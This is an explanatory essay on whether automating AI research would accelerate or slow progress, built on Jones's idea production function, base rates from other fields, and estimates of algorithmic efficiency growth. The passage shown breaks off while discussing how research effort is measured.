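# Would automating AI research make further capability gains easier or harder?

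## The question and the equation used to answer it

AI research is the search for better ways to build, train and run AI systems. People did almost all of it until recently, but AI companies now hand a growing share to their own models. Each improvement in AI adds research labour, because the improved systems can do more of the next round of research. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, holds steady if the two balance, and otherwise slows down, even with machines doing the research.

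The case for a speed-up goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one than people could, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the argument relies on repetition, with each system building a successor that is better at AI research.

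Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short. Suppose a machine needs a year to find an improvement that makes its successor 10% better at research, and the next improvement of the same size is 20% harder to find. The successor then needs about thirteen months to find it. If the pattern continues, each machine still designs a better one, as Good supposed, but each generation takes longer than the last.

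*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Older technologies had such loops too. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which help produce better chips. The argument is therefore about how strong the AI loop is, rather than whether it exists.

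### Where AI progress comes from

AI systems have improved because developers used more computing power, better algorithms, and more or better data. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, attributes most of the improvement to computing power and algorithms. Faster chips and larger clusters gave developers more training compute, the computing power used to produce a model. Better training techniques, model designs and code let them get more out of each unit of compute. Data overlaps with algorithms, since some advances in method, such as better filtering of training text, improve the data a model learns from.

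Of these, algorithms can feed back fastest. New chips take longer to arrive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) holds the stock of chips fixed because it is unlikely to respond within the short periods that people worry about. This narrows Good's question to whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating, with the same chips and human staff. A large and rapid acceleration of this kind is called a software-only intelligence explosion.

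Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures the software side. It doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach a given level of capability. As one simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues use the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled about nine and a half times in those seven years, or roughly once every nine months.

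### Jones's equation

Researchers who model the loop usually start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was repairing a failed prediction. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more research would grow at a faster rate, and the record of the industrialized countries did not fit. Jones proposed a modified model that did, in which ideas can get harder to find as knowledge advances. Applied to AI, this idea production function is:

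growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

The growth rate is the proportion by which A rises per year. E is the effort to find better methods, which consists of human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments. A larger value of the constant θ (theta) makes A grow faster, but does not affect whether growth speeds up or slows down over time.

The exponent β (beta) measures the fishing-out effect, which is how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as the technology advances. If effort stays the same, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. With β = 0, past progress doesn't affect how hard the next percentage gain is. With β = 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, so a fixed team adds the same absolute amount each year to a growing total. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text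 from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on, neither of which can be discovered again. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors show the same pattern, with steady growth requiring more and more research.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the duplication effect. Twice as many researchers working at the same time rarely make twice as many discoveries, because some pursue the same idea and others wait for a colleague's result. Doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is 2 when λ = 1 and about 1.4 when λ = 0.5.

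For A to grow at a steady rate, research effort E has to rise just fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty, which means β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of effort. This ratio is the returns to software research, r, the number of times AI software doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles. In an ordinary economy, lasting growth needs research effort that keeps growing. As Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, that ultimately requires a growing population so long as people do the research.

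### When software supplies the researchers

AI could remove the dependence on population. Suppose AI systems can do all the research that people do. The size of a company's automated workforce then depends on its inference compute, the chips on which it runs finished models, and on how much computing power each automated researcher uses. If better software halves that amount, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, accordingly make AI labour proportional to algorithm quality times inference compute. They add human labour on top, but a fixed human staff matters less and less as A grows. Leaving it out, and writing C for the chips:

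E = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (C · A)^λ = θ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

A now works in both directions. It raises the growth rate through λ, because better software means more researchers, and lowers it through β, because the remaining discoveries are harder. Since the chips are fixed, the direction depends only on the exponent λ − β:

- If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates.
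- If λ equals β, the growth rate stays constant, and A grows exponentially.
- If λ is less than β, the growth rate falls as A rises. A keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential.

Progress accelerates if λ > β, which is equivalent to r = λ/β > 1. Epoch AI calls the outcome above this threshold "foom" and the outcome below it "fizzle", terms it borrows from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

Automating research can speed up progress even if ideas are getting harder to find. The finding that they are means only that β is above zero, and r still exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. When A doubles, a company needs 2^(1/r) times as much research effort to keep progress at its old rate, and the doubling itself supplies twice as much. With r = 1.2, the company needs only about 1.8 times the effort, so progress speeds up even as discoveries get harder. With r = 0.8, it needs about 2.4 times the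 effort, so progress slows.

Without AI labour, the condition for acceleration would be much stricter. Progress by a human team of fixed size could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each percentage gain made the next one easier.

The same opposing effects appear in richer models. In the model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in one sector helps research in others, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, using a single ratio. It finds that the change to self-amplifying progress depends on the structure of the loop and need not come at any particular level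 of model capability.

The shortcut E = C · A assumes that thinking is the only input to research. Epoch AI warns that the equation overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on experiments, which may not need less computing power as software improves. The equation also requires A to measure how efficiently a company can run its automated researchers, but much of the historical data, including the GPT-2 figure, concerns how efficiently it can train a model. Finally, the equation describes a workforce that grows in number while each worker stays equally clever. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, because developers could spend some of the effort on making the systems smarter.

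### A worked example

If β = 1, the exponent λ − β is 0.2 when r = 1.2 and −0.2 when r = 0.8. Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024, slightly more than the gain on the GPT-2 measure since 2019. Over those ten doublings, the growth rate is multiplied by 1,024^0.2, or 4, when r = 1.2 and by 1,024^(−0.2), or one quarter, when r = 0.8.

Doubling times move the opposite way, because a higher growth rate means a shorter wait. At r = 1.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%, and the next doubling takes about 13% less time. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months in every case, the equation gives these times:

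| Returns to software research | First doubling | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Total for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| r = 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 48 months | 20.2 years |

The early differences are small. To know which side of the threshold the process was on, an observer who saw only the first two doublings would have to distinguish 10.4 months from 12 using imperfect measurements of A.

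Setting β = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but makes λ equal to r, so the accelerating case needs λ = 1.2, meaning that twice the researchers make more than twice the discoveries. Jones allows any positive λ, but Tadepalli caps it at 1, as do Whitfill and Wu. More ordinary values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, also give r = 1.2, but the exponent λ − β is then only 0.1, and after ten doublings the growth rate has doubled instead of quadrupling. The exponent equals β(r − 1), so r determines its sign and β scales its size. Two forecasters can therefore agree on r and disagree about how sharp the acceleration would be.

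### Speed-up, acceleration and infinity

Arguments about automated AI research often combine claims that need separate evidence. The most modest is that automation gives progress a one-time speed-up, which can happen at any r. If r = 0.8 and β = 1, as before, and A has been doubling every year, a sudden tenfold increase in research effort from automated researchers raises the growth rate about 6.3-fold. With the chips fixed, the growth rate then declines because r is below 1 (technically a "fizzle"), but it returns to its old level only after A has risen 10,000-fold. That rise takes about six years, compared with about thirteen at the old pace.

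Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. It means that the growth rate keeps rising even when outside inputs such as people and chips stay fixed, and in this model it requires r > 1. Tadepalli defines it by what happens to the growth rate as A becomes very large, to exclude temporary rises. Full automation of research does not guarantee it, though Cunningham and colleagues observe that some writers have treated automation as sufficient. They add that the condition can hold for a while and then fail, because β and λ can change. For example, if AI speeds up work on only some of the algorithms that go into a model, the others eventually limit overall progress and the acceleration ends.

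The most extreme claim, that A grows to infinity in finite time, follows from the equation whenever r stays above 1. In the worked example with r = 1.2, the doubling times of 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on add up to about 93 months even if there are infinitely many doublings, so in the model A passes every finite level within eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting the world at some earlier point. The equation can still describe many doublings before that point.

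In Jones's equation, acceleration and growth to infinity at a fixed date both occur when r > 1, which helps explain why people confuse them. But Ord shows that in other models growth can be faster than any exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date, for instance when each pass round the loop has a minimum length. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity, while Tadepalli uses "software-driven intelligence explosion" for self-sustaining acceleration. Readers therefore need to know an author's definition to interpret a probability attached to either phrase.

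### Other notations for the same equation

Authors write Jones's equation in several ways, and the letter r does not always mean the same thing. The versions differ largely in whether the left-hand side is the growth rate of A or the amount by which A rises per year. Multiplying the growth rate by A gives the yearly rise, and it changes the exponent on A from −β to 1 − β, which Whitfill and Wu call φ (phi). Ord also substitutes AI labour into the equation and uses r for the whole resulting exponent on A. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed.

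The last column of the table converts a single case, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, into each notation.

| Source | Quantity to compare with 1 | In the symbols used here | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | r | λ/β | 1.2 |
| Whitfill and Wu | φ + λ | 1 − β + λ | 1.1 |
| Ord | r | 1 + λ − β | 1.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity of yearly improvement to A | 1 − β + λ | 1.1 |

Whitfill and Wu's condition takes this form only when extra thinking can readily replace computing power for experiments. All four quantities cross 1 at the same point, so any of them can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their sizes are not comparable. For example, an r of 1.1 under Ord's definition corresponds to an r of 1.2 when r is defined as λ/β. The two definitions give the same value when β = 1, which makes confusing them an easy mistake to miss.

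At φ = 0.5, past discoveries help researchers make larger absolute improvements, but percentage improvements get harder because β is also 0.5. A positive φ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ideas are getting easier to find. Jones uses both forms and notes that at φ below zero, or β above 1, even absolute improvements become harder.

### From the equation to an answer

Whether r exceeds 1 for AI research has to be measured. Economists have decades of data on how fast research became harder in other fields, which provides a base rate. The record of AI software gives a more direct estimate, but it needs corrections for the computing power that experiments use, for research tasks that AI cannot yet do, and for how much more a smarter researcher discovers. The length of each cycle and the upper limits on efficiency determine how fast and how far any acceleration could run. Takeoff models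 combine these factors to simulate the whole loop, and the progress that AI companies made in 2025 and 2026 offers a check on the forecasts.

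## See how fast research has become harder in other fields

Many technologies have longer records than AI, so a forecaster can start by looking at how quickly research became harder in those fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes the broadest comparison, covering computer chips, crops, medicines, individual firms and the US economy since the 1930s. In nearly every case, research effort rose a great deal while each unit of effort produced a smaller percentage improvement.

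### How Bloom and colleagues measured it

They define research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by the number of effective researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. If such workers earn $100,000 a year, a company that spends $10 million a year on research has 100 effective researchers, however it splits the money between salaries and equipment.

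The measure of output depends on the field. For chips it is the number of transistors each one holds, and for crops the yield per acre. For the whole economy it is total factor productivity, which is how much the country produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

In Jones's equation with λ set to 1, research productivity equals θ · A^(−β) and r equals 1/β. Research productivity falls by about β percent each time the technology improves by one percent, so β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of output.

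| Field and measure of output | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| US corn yields, counting research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| US corn yields, adding research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
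| New medicines approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | – | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Medicines have no β because the output is a count of new drugs, not a percentage improvement. Research effort on medicines rose about ninefold over the period, while approvals per effective researcher fell about fivefold, so yearly approvals less than doubled.

For the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s and research productivity fell 41-fold. Productivity fell by a larger factor than effort rose because growth also slowed. At that rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 or 14 years to keep growth steady. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for the whole economy and got a slightly lower r, about 0.25.

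### The calculation for chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That gives 21.5 doublings over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold in the same period, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

Yearly rates give the same answer. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year with continuous compounding, and an 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years is about 6.7% a year. Because the growth rate of chips held steady, research productivity must have fallen as fast as effort rose, so β is 6.7 divided by 35, or 0.19. This assumes λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, β would be half as large, but r would stay the same because, on a path of steady growth, it is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort.

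Dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives a misleading estimate of r when productivity growth is speeding up or slowing down. US productivity grew by about 1.65% a year while research effort grew by 4.3%, a ratio of 0.38. But productivity growth was slowing, so that ratio is too high. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, and dividing 5.1 by 1.65 gives a β of 3.1 and an r (1/β) of 0.32. The difference is small here, but it could be large in a young field where research effort has just surged.

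The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. In the January 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, chip research had grown 75-fold since the early 1970s instead of 18-fold. That is 6.2 doublings, which would lower r to about 3.5, still far above the threshold of 1.

### Why falling research productivity does not settle the question

The value of r is about sixteen times as high for chips as for the economy as a whole, even though research productivity fell faster in chips, by 6.8% a year against 5.1%. The rates of decline alone are therefore a poor guide to which is the better place to do research.

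The yearly rate is misleading because chips also advanced about twenty times as fast as the economy's productivity. A feedback loop depends on how much harder research gets each time the technology doubles. Research gets about 14% harder with each doubling for chips, while each doubling of the economy's productivity makes the next percentage gain 8.6 times as hard. If doubling a technology also doubled the research effort behind it, as in the loop where better software provides more AI researchers, the extra effort would easily outweigh a 14% increase in difficulty but fall far short of an 8.6-fold one.

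Clancy's literature review, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes as striking the increasing amount of research needed to make progress across varied domains. This is good evidence that β is above zero in most fields, but it doesn't show whether β exceeds λ.

### The value of r depends on the units

The r of 5 for chips depends on measuring progress by transistor count, so it doesn't mean "five times the threshold". Transistors cover an area, so halving the width of the smallest features on a chip makes room for four times as many. If we measured progress by feature width instead, the same research would have produced half as many doublings, and r would be 2.5. The semiconductor industry's productivity, a more economic measure of the same field, also gives 2.5.

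The threshold of 1 applies only if output means whatever feeds back into research, which for AI is the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. There is no obvious way to convert transistors or bushels of corn into that unit. The figures from other fields are therefore better for ranking technologies and showing how wide the range is than for supplying a number to use directly in the equation.

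### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Several economists dispute the result for the whole economy. They accept that research spending has risen faster than growth, but argue that the problem arises at some step between finding an idea and measuring the growth it produces.

Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years, which let them separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine: from research to ideas, and from ideas to growth. They found that patents per unit of research input have gone up, and that a one percent rise in research comes with at least as large a percentage rise in patents as it used to. Firms whose patenting grew faster also raised their output per worker faster, and this link has been fairly steady. An earlier version, which Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to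 find, not ideas* (2025) quotes, also reports little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. If neither step has weakened, weak growth must have other causes.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer a different explanation in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, using Census Bureau data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They estimated that the productivity gain a firm gets from doing more research has risen sharply. But rivals' research has also become more effective, so each innovation loses its value sooner. The researchers argue that firms therefore accumulate useful research more slowly, which reduces how much research adds to productivity growth.

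These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies measure different things. Bloom and colleagues measure how many researchers it takes to produce one percent of growth, while Fort and colleagues count patents, which are closer to absolute improvements than to percentage ones. If every researcher produced one patent a year forever, and every patent added the same fixed amount to productivity, patents per researcher would never fall, but percentage growth would still slow, as it does whenever β = 1.

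On this reading, rising patents per researcher would put β below 1 and, with λ near 1, would raise r for the economy above the threshold. But the reading is generous, because firms can file more patents for the same amount of invention, and the link between patents and productivity may be weak even if it is steady. If 10% more patents brings only 1% more productivity, an r of 2 measured in patents becomes 0.2 measured in productivity.

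The finding on manufacturers has a similar limit. A firm gains when its new product displaces a competitor's, but the industry gains only the difference between the two products. Private returns to research can therefore rise even if the technology as a whole, which A represents in Jones's equation, advances no faster.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, raises a more basic objection by questioning whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The objection is fair for living standards, since people might be content with steady absolute gains, but percentage growth is the right benchmark for automated research because the automated workforce grows in proportion to A.

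The dissent does make the economy-wide estimate less reliable. If part of the slowdown in US productivity has nothing to do with research, then 3.1 overstates β and 0.32 understates r. The estimate for chips is unaffected because it is based on transistor counts, not national productivity.

### Errors in counting research effort

Measuring research effort by spending, without adjusting for rising pay, is a common error that makes research look harder than it is. If researchers' pay rose by 5% a year, spending on chip research would have grown by 11.7% a year while effort grew by 6.7%, and using the spending figure would put r at 3 instead of 5. The faster pay rises, the larger the error. AI companies have sharply bid up the pay of leading researchers, so their budgets are a poor guide to how much research they do.

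Using headcounts can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If each researcher uses more equipment every year, the number of people understates the growth of effort, and the estimate of r is too high. Bloom and colleagues avoid this by converting all research spending into effective researchers. For AI, the equipment is mostly computing power for experiments, which may not be interchangeable with people at any price.

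Many estimates also leave out knowledge that a field borrows from others. Chip makers relied on advances in optics, chemistry and design software, and someone else paid for much of that research. Since r depends on how fast research effort grows, not its level, the omission is harmless if outside research grew at the same pace as research inside the field, but it makes r too high if outside research grew faster. In agriculture, for example, Bloom and colleagues got a β of 2.2 (an r of 0.45) when they compared US farm productivity with US research, and a β of 3.3 (an r of 0.3) when they used worldwide research over a slightly different period.

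Davidson and colleagues include such borrowing between fields in their model of research across sectors. It is a particular problem for a software-only explosion, which assumes that hardware stops improving. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds, and suggests that better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, some of software's past progress came from research on chips, and software would improve more slowly with a fixed stock of them.

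### Which field does AI research resemble?

Chips are the most optimistic choice. Like AI software, they improved exponentially for decades towards targets that engineers could measure, and whenever one manufacturing method neared its limits, firms moved to another. But chips are famous because they improved so much. A forecaster who looks for a past technology that advanced as quickly as AI will tend to find fields with a high r, because output growth is the numerator of r. The comparison should also include research effort, which has grown far faster in AI than the 6.7% a year in chips.

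The economy-wide figure avoids this selection because it includes technologies that stagnated as well as those that took off. It also captures gains from new fields. Research could get harder for every existing product while inventors keep creating new kinds of product where easy gains remain. The 2017 draft considers the extreme case, in which all growth comes from new kinds of product and only the economy-wide record could show whether research is getting harder. That record also shows a steep decline in research productivity. A new approach to training AI might similarly open up more easy discoveries, but the economy-wide record suggests that we shouldn't count on it.

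One reason to doubt the economy as a base rate is that most of what it produces has little in common with software. A better way to run a hospital or a building site spreads slowly and depends on people, regulations and old equipment, all of which affect measured productivity, whereas better code can run on every machine a company owns within days. Another reason is that there is disagreement about what drives the productivity figures.

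Other software is the closest match, as Epoch AI argues. As in AI research, programmers write code, test it and keep what performs better. Researchers can also measure output as computing power saved, which is much closer to the unit that the loop requires. But data is scarce, and the estimates for chess engines and other programs fall on both sides of 1.

Forecasters can guard against picking the field that supports their existing view by settling their reasons for choosing a field before looking at its r, and then reporting how much the answer depends on that choice. Suppose a forecaster uses only chips and the whole economy and averages them on a logarithmic scale, so that doubling r counts as much as halving it. Equal weights give an r of about 1.3, while putting two thirds of the weight on the economy gives 0.8. A modest change of opinion about which field AI resembles can therefore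 turn a forecast of acceleration into one of slowdown, even before allowing for the mismatch in units. The base rate justifies a wide range of starting estimates on both sides of 1, and even a modest amount of direct evidence about AI software should be able to move them.

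## Estimate how much software progress research effort buys

The record for AI software is short, but it is long enough to estimate r directly, as with chips, by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues do this with round numbers. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did the staff of the leading companies and the stock of AI chips. Each doubling of effort therefore came with one doubling of efficiency, so r is 1.

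That answer lies exactly on the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, so a small error in either growth rate changes the conclusion. The ratio r is calculated from doublings. If efficiency rose tenfold a year while effort tripled, r would be 3.32 doublings divided by 1.58, or 2.1. It is easy to divide the yearly multiples by mistake, which would give 3.3.

### Why the ratio equals r, and when it doesn't

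Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_E for the growth rate of effort. Taking logarithms of both sides of Jones's equation, and then looking at how each side changes over time, gives:

proportional change in g_A per year = λ · g_E − β · g_A

When progress is steady, the left side is zero and g_A/g_E equals λ/β, or r. When it isn't, rearranging the same line shows the size of the error:

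g_A / g_E = r − (proportional change in g_A per year) / (β · g_E)

The ratio is below the true r while progress is speeding up and above it while progress is slowing down. For example, if λ and β are both 1, the true r is 1. If effort then starts to triple every year in a field where efficiency has been growing half as fast, the ratio starts at 0.5 and takes two years to reach 0.9.

Chess programs show how large the error can be. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source program whose developers measure how much playing strength each new version adds. The developers also know how much strength a faster computer adds, so the paper could convert each improvement into computing power saved. It measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by about 55% a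 year and testing by 23%, so the ratio of the two growth rates was 2.4.

But the researchers also had 255 separate measurements of efficiency, enough to fit Jones's equation itself. The fit gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With those exponents, if a program gains 55% a year from 23% more testing, its rate of improvement must be falling by roughly 17% a year. The simple ratio overstates r because it is accurate only when the rate of improvement is steady. The corrected estimate puts chess slightly below the threshold instead of far above it, although the standard error leaves room for values above 1. This estimate could still be off, because volunteers may run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case progress also drives effort.

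Nobody has a series this good for language models. Researchers have average growth rates over several years, so they mostly have to assume progress was steady. When efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from the data but not λ or β separately, so they can't tell how sharp any acceleration would be.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Researchers commonly measure software progress in two ways. One is to pick a level of capability and fit a trend line through the models that reached it with successively less training compute. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to computing power and release date. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used mainly the second method on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold a year.

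That figure became the standard one, but it is best treated as a historical estimate. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives its 95% range, after an update to the data, as 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The method also assumed that all developers had equally good software on any given date. Ho accepts that this is false and that correcting for it might lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

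Later estimates cover more of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues report Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 estimate as about 3.5-fold a year, while Ho lists it as threefold, with a range from twofold to 40-fold. Ho's own best guess in 2026 is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. It includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. There is little public data on that stage. The highest figure, 60-fold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws a line for each capability level and averages the slopes using subjective weights. Ho reports that the median slope is only 16-fold.

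Part of the disagreement is about what counts as capability. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the yearly gain at about 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold for predicting text and for two tests of general and scientific knowledge, but above tenfold for mathematics and coding. Developers have worked hard on those two skills, which are closer to what an automated researcher needs. But training aimed at the tests could also inflate the results most easily for those skills.

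Prices offer a check that doesn't need anyone's training data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell fivefold to tenfold a year. After restricting the comparison to open models, to control for competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Ho's older figure and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three numbers are close, but the price-based figure is nearer than Ho's to the A that the feedback loop requires, because it concerns the cost of running a model rather than training one.

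### Progress that appears only at large scale

All of these figures treat efficiency as one number that applies to models of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by looking for the individual discoveries behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computing power the older versions needed to predict text equally well.

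Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining individual discoveries this way exaggerates progress. Even including published estimates for untested improvements, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

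The missing progress appeared when the models got bigger. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the LSTM that grows with computing power, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352-fold, even for an early Transformer. A second change, a better balance between model size and amount of data, contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the researchers' reconstructed total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

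Measured efficiency can therefore rise in years when nobody discovers anything. Suppose a company trains the same design with more computing power each year. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the design is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. A forecaster would record rapid progress with the LSTM as the baseline but none with the ordinary Transformer.

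This matters for r because dividing output by effort counts gains from larger training runs as the result of research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect, using larger figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing training compute, but about every 13 months at a fixed budget of 10^18 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards. If effort tripled each year, r would be 1.1 at the first pace and 0.6 at the second. Even the slower pace comes almost entirely from one discovery, the Transformer.

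Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what could happen if training compute stopped growing. The usual assumption is that capability equals A · T, where T is training compute, so that better algorithms help without limit. As an extreme alternative they propose:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but those algorithms wouldn't help until training runs got bigger.

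There are good reasons not to go that far. Gundlach's largest LSTM experiments used roughly 100,000 times less computing power than the 2023 training runs to which the team extrapolated, so a small error in the slope would produce a large error in the result. Forethought argues that the finding could even count in favour of an explosion. If some algorithms become useful only on larger computers, a company that stopped expanding at a very large scale might still have many left to discover. The slow progress at 10^18 operations would then be a poor guide to progress at the scale where research is automated.

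Scale also can't explain all of the improvement in capabilities. Ho points out that they improved in the year before his essay though training compute didn't grow much, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Most estimates of "algorithmic progress" count any improvement that computing power can't explain, so they include better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data accounts for most of this progress. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet it performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3 having more training data, and data much closer to the tasks used to judge models. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text, and they pay experts to write questions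 and worked answers. Millidge put revenue at Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each.

The essay rests mainly on experience in the field, but it proposes the clean test of training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe and one public collection of text, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest computing budget, the newer data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

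The result supports Millidge's view for small models, but it may not apply to large ones. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one has capacity to spare, and heavy filtering leaves a large model with too little text to train on. Patel and Han add that many advances in model design made enormous training runs possible without saving any computing power at small scale, so their experiment doesn't measure the benefit of those advances.

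If data accounted for most of the software progress, the usual estimates of r omit an input. Counts of AI researchers, for example, exclude the thousands of contractors who write questions and answers. If spending on data grew faster than the research effort in the denominator, the measured r is too high. The effect of automation would then depend on the kind of data. Filtering the web is easy to automate, because an AI system can train models on two versions of a dataset and compare the results. But the web is finite, and most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to be a one-time gain and see more room for improvement in post-training data, such as practice environments, which AI systems could help design.

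A related problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model appears to need little training compute because the compute used to train the large model isn't counted. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Such gains are much better evidence of how fast others can catch up with the best models than of how fast the best models can improve, since a model at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

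### How fast research effort has grown

The denominator, growth in research effort, gets less attention than the numerator, although an error in either distorts the estimate equally. Headcount is the simplest measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite total staff at the leading companies growing about twofold to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. But total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, and headcount ignores the computing power that researchers use.

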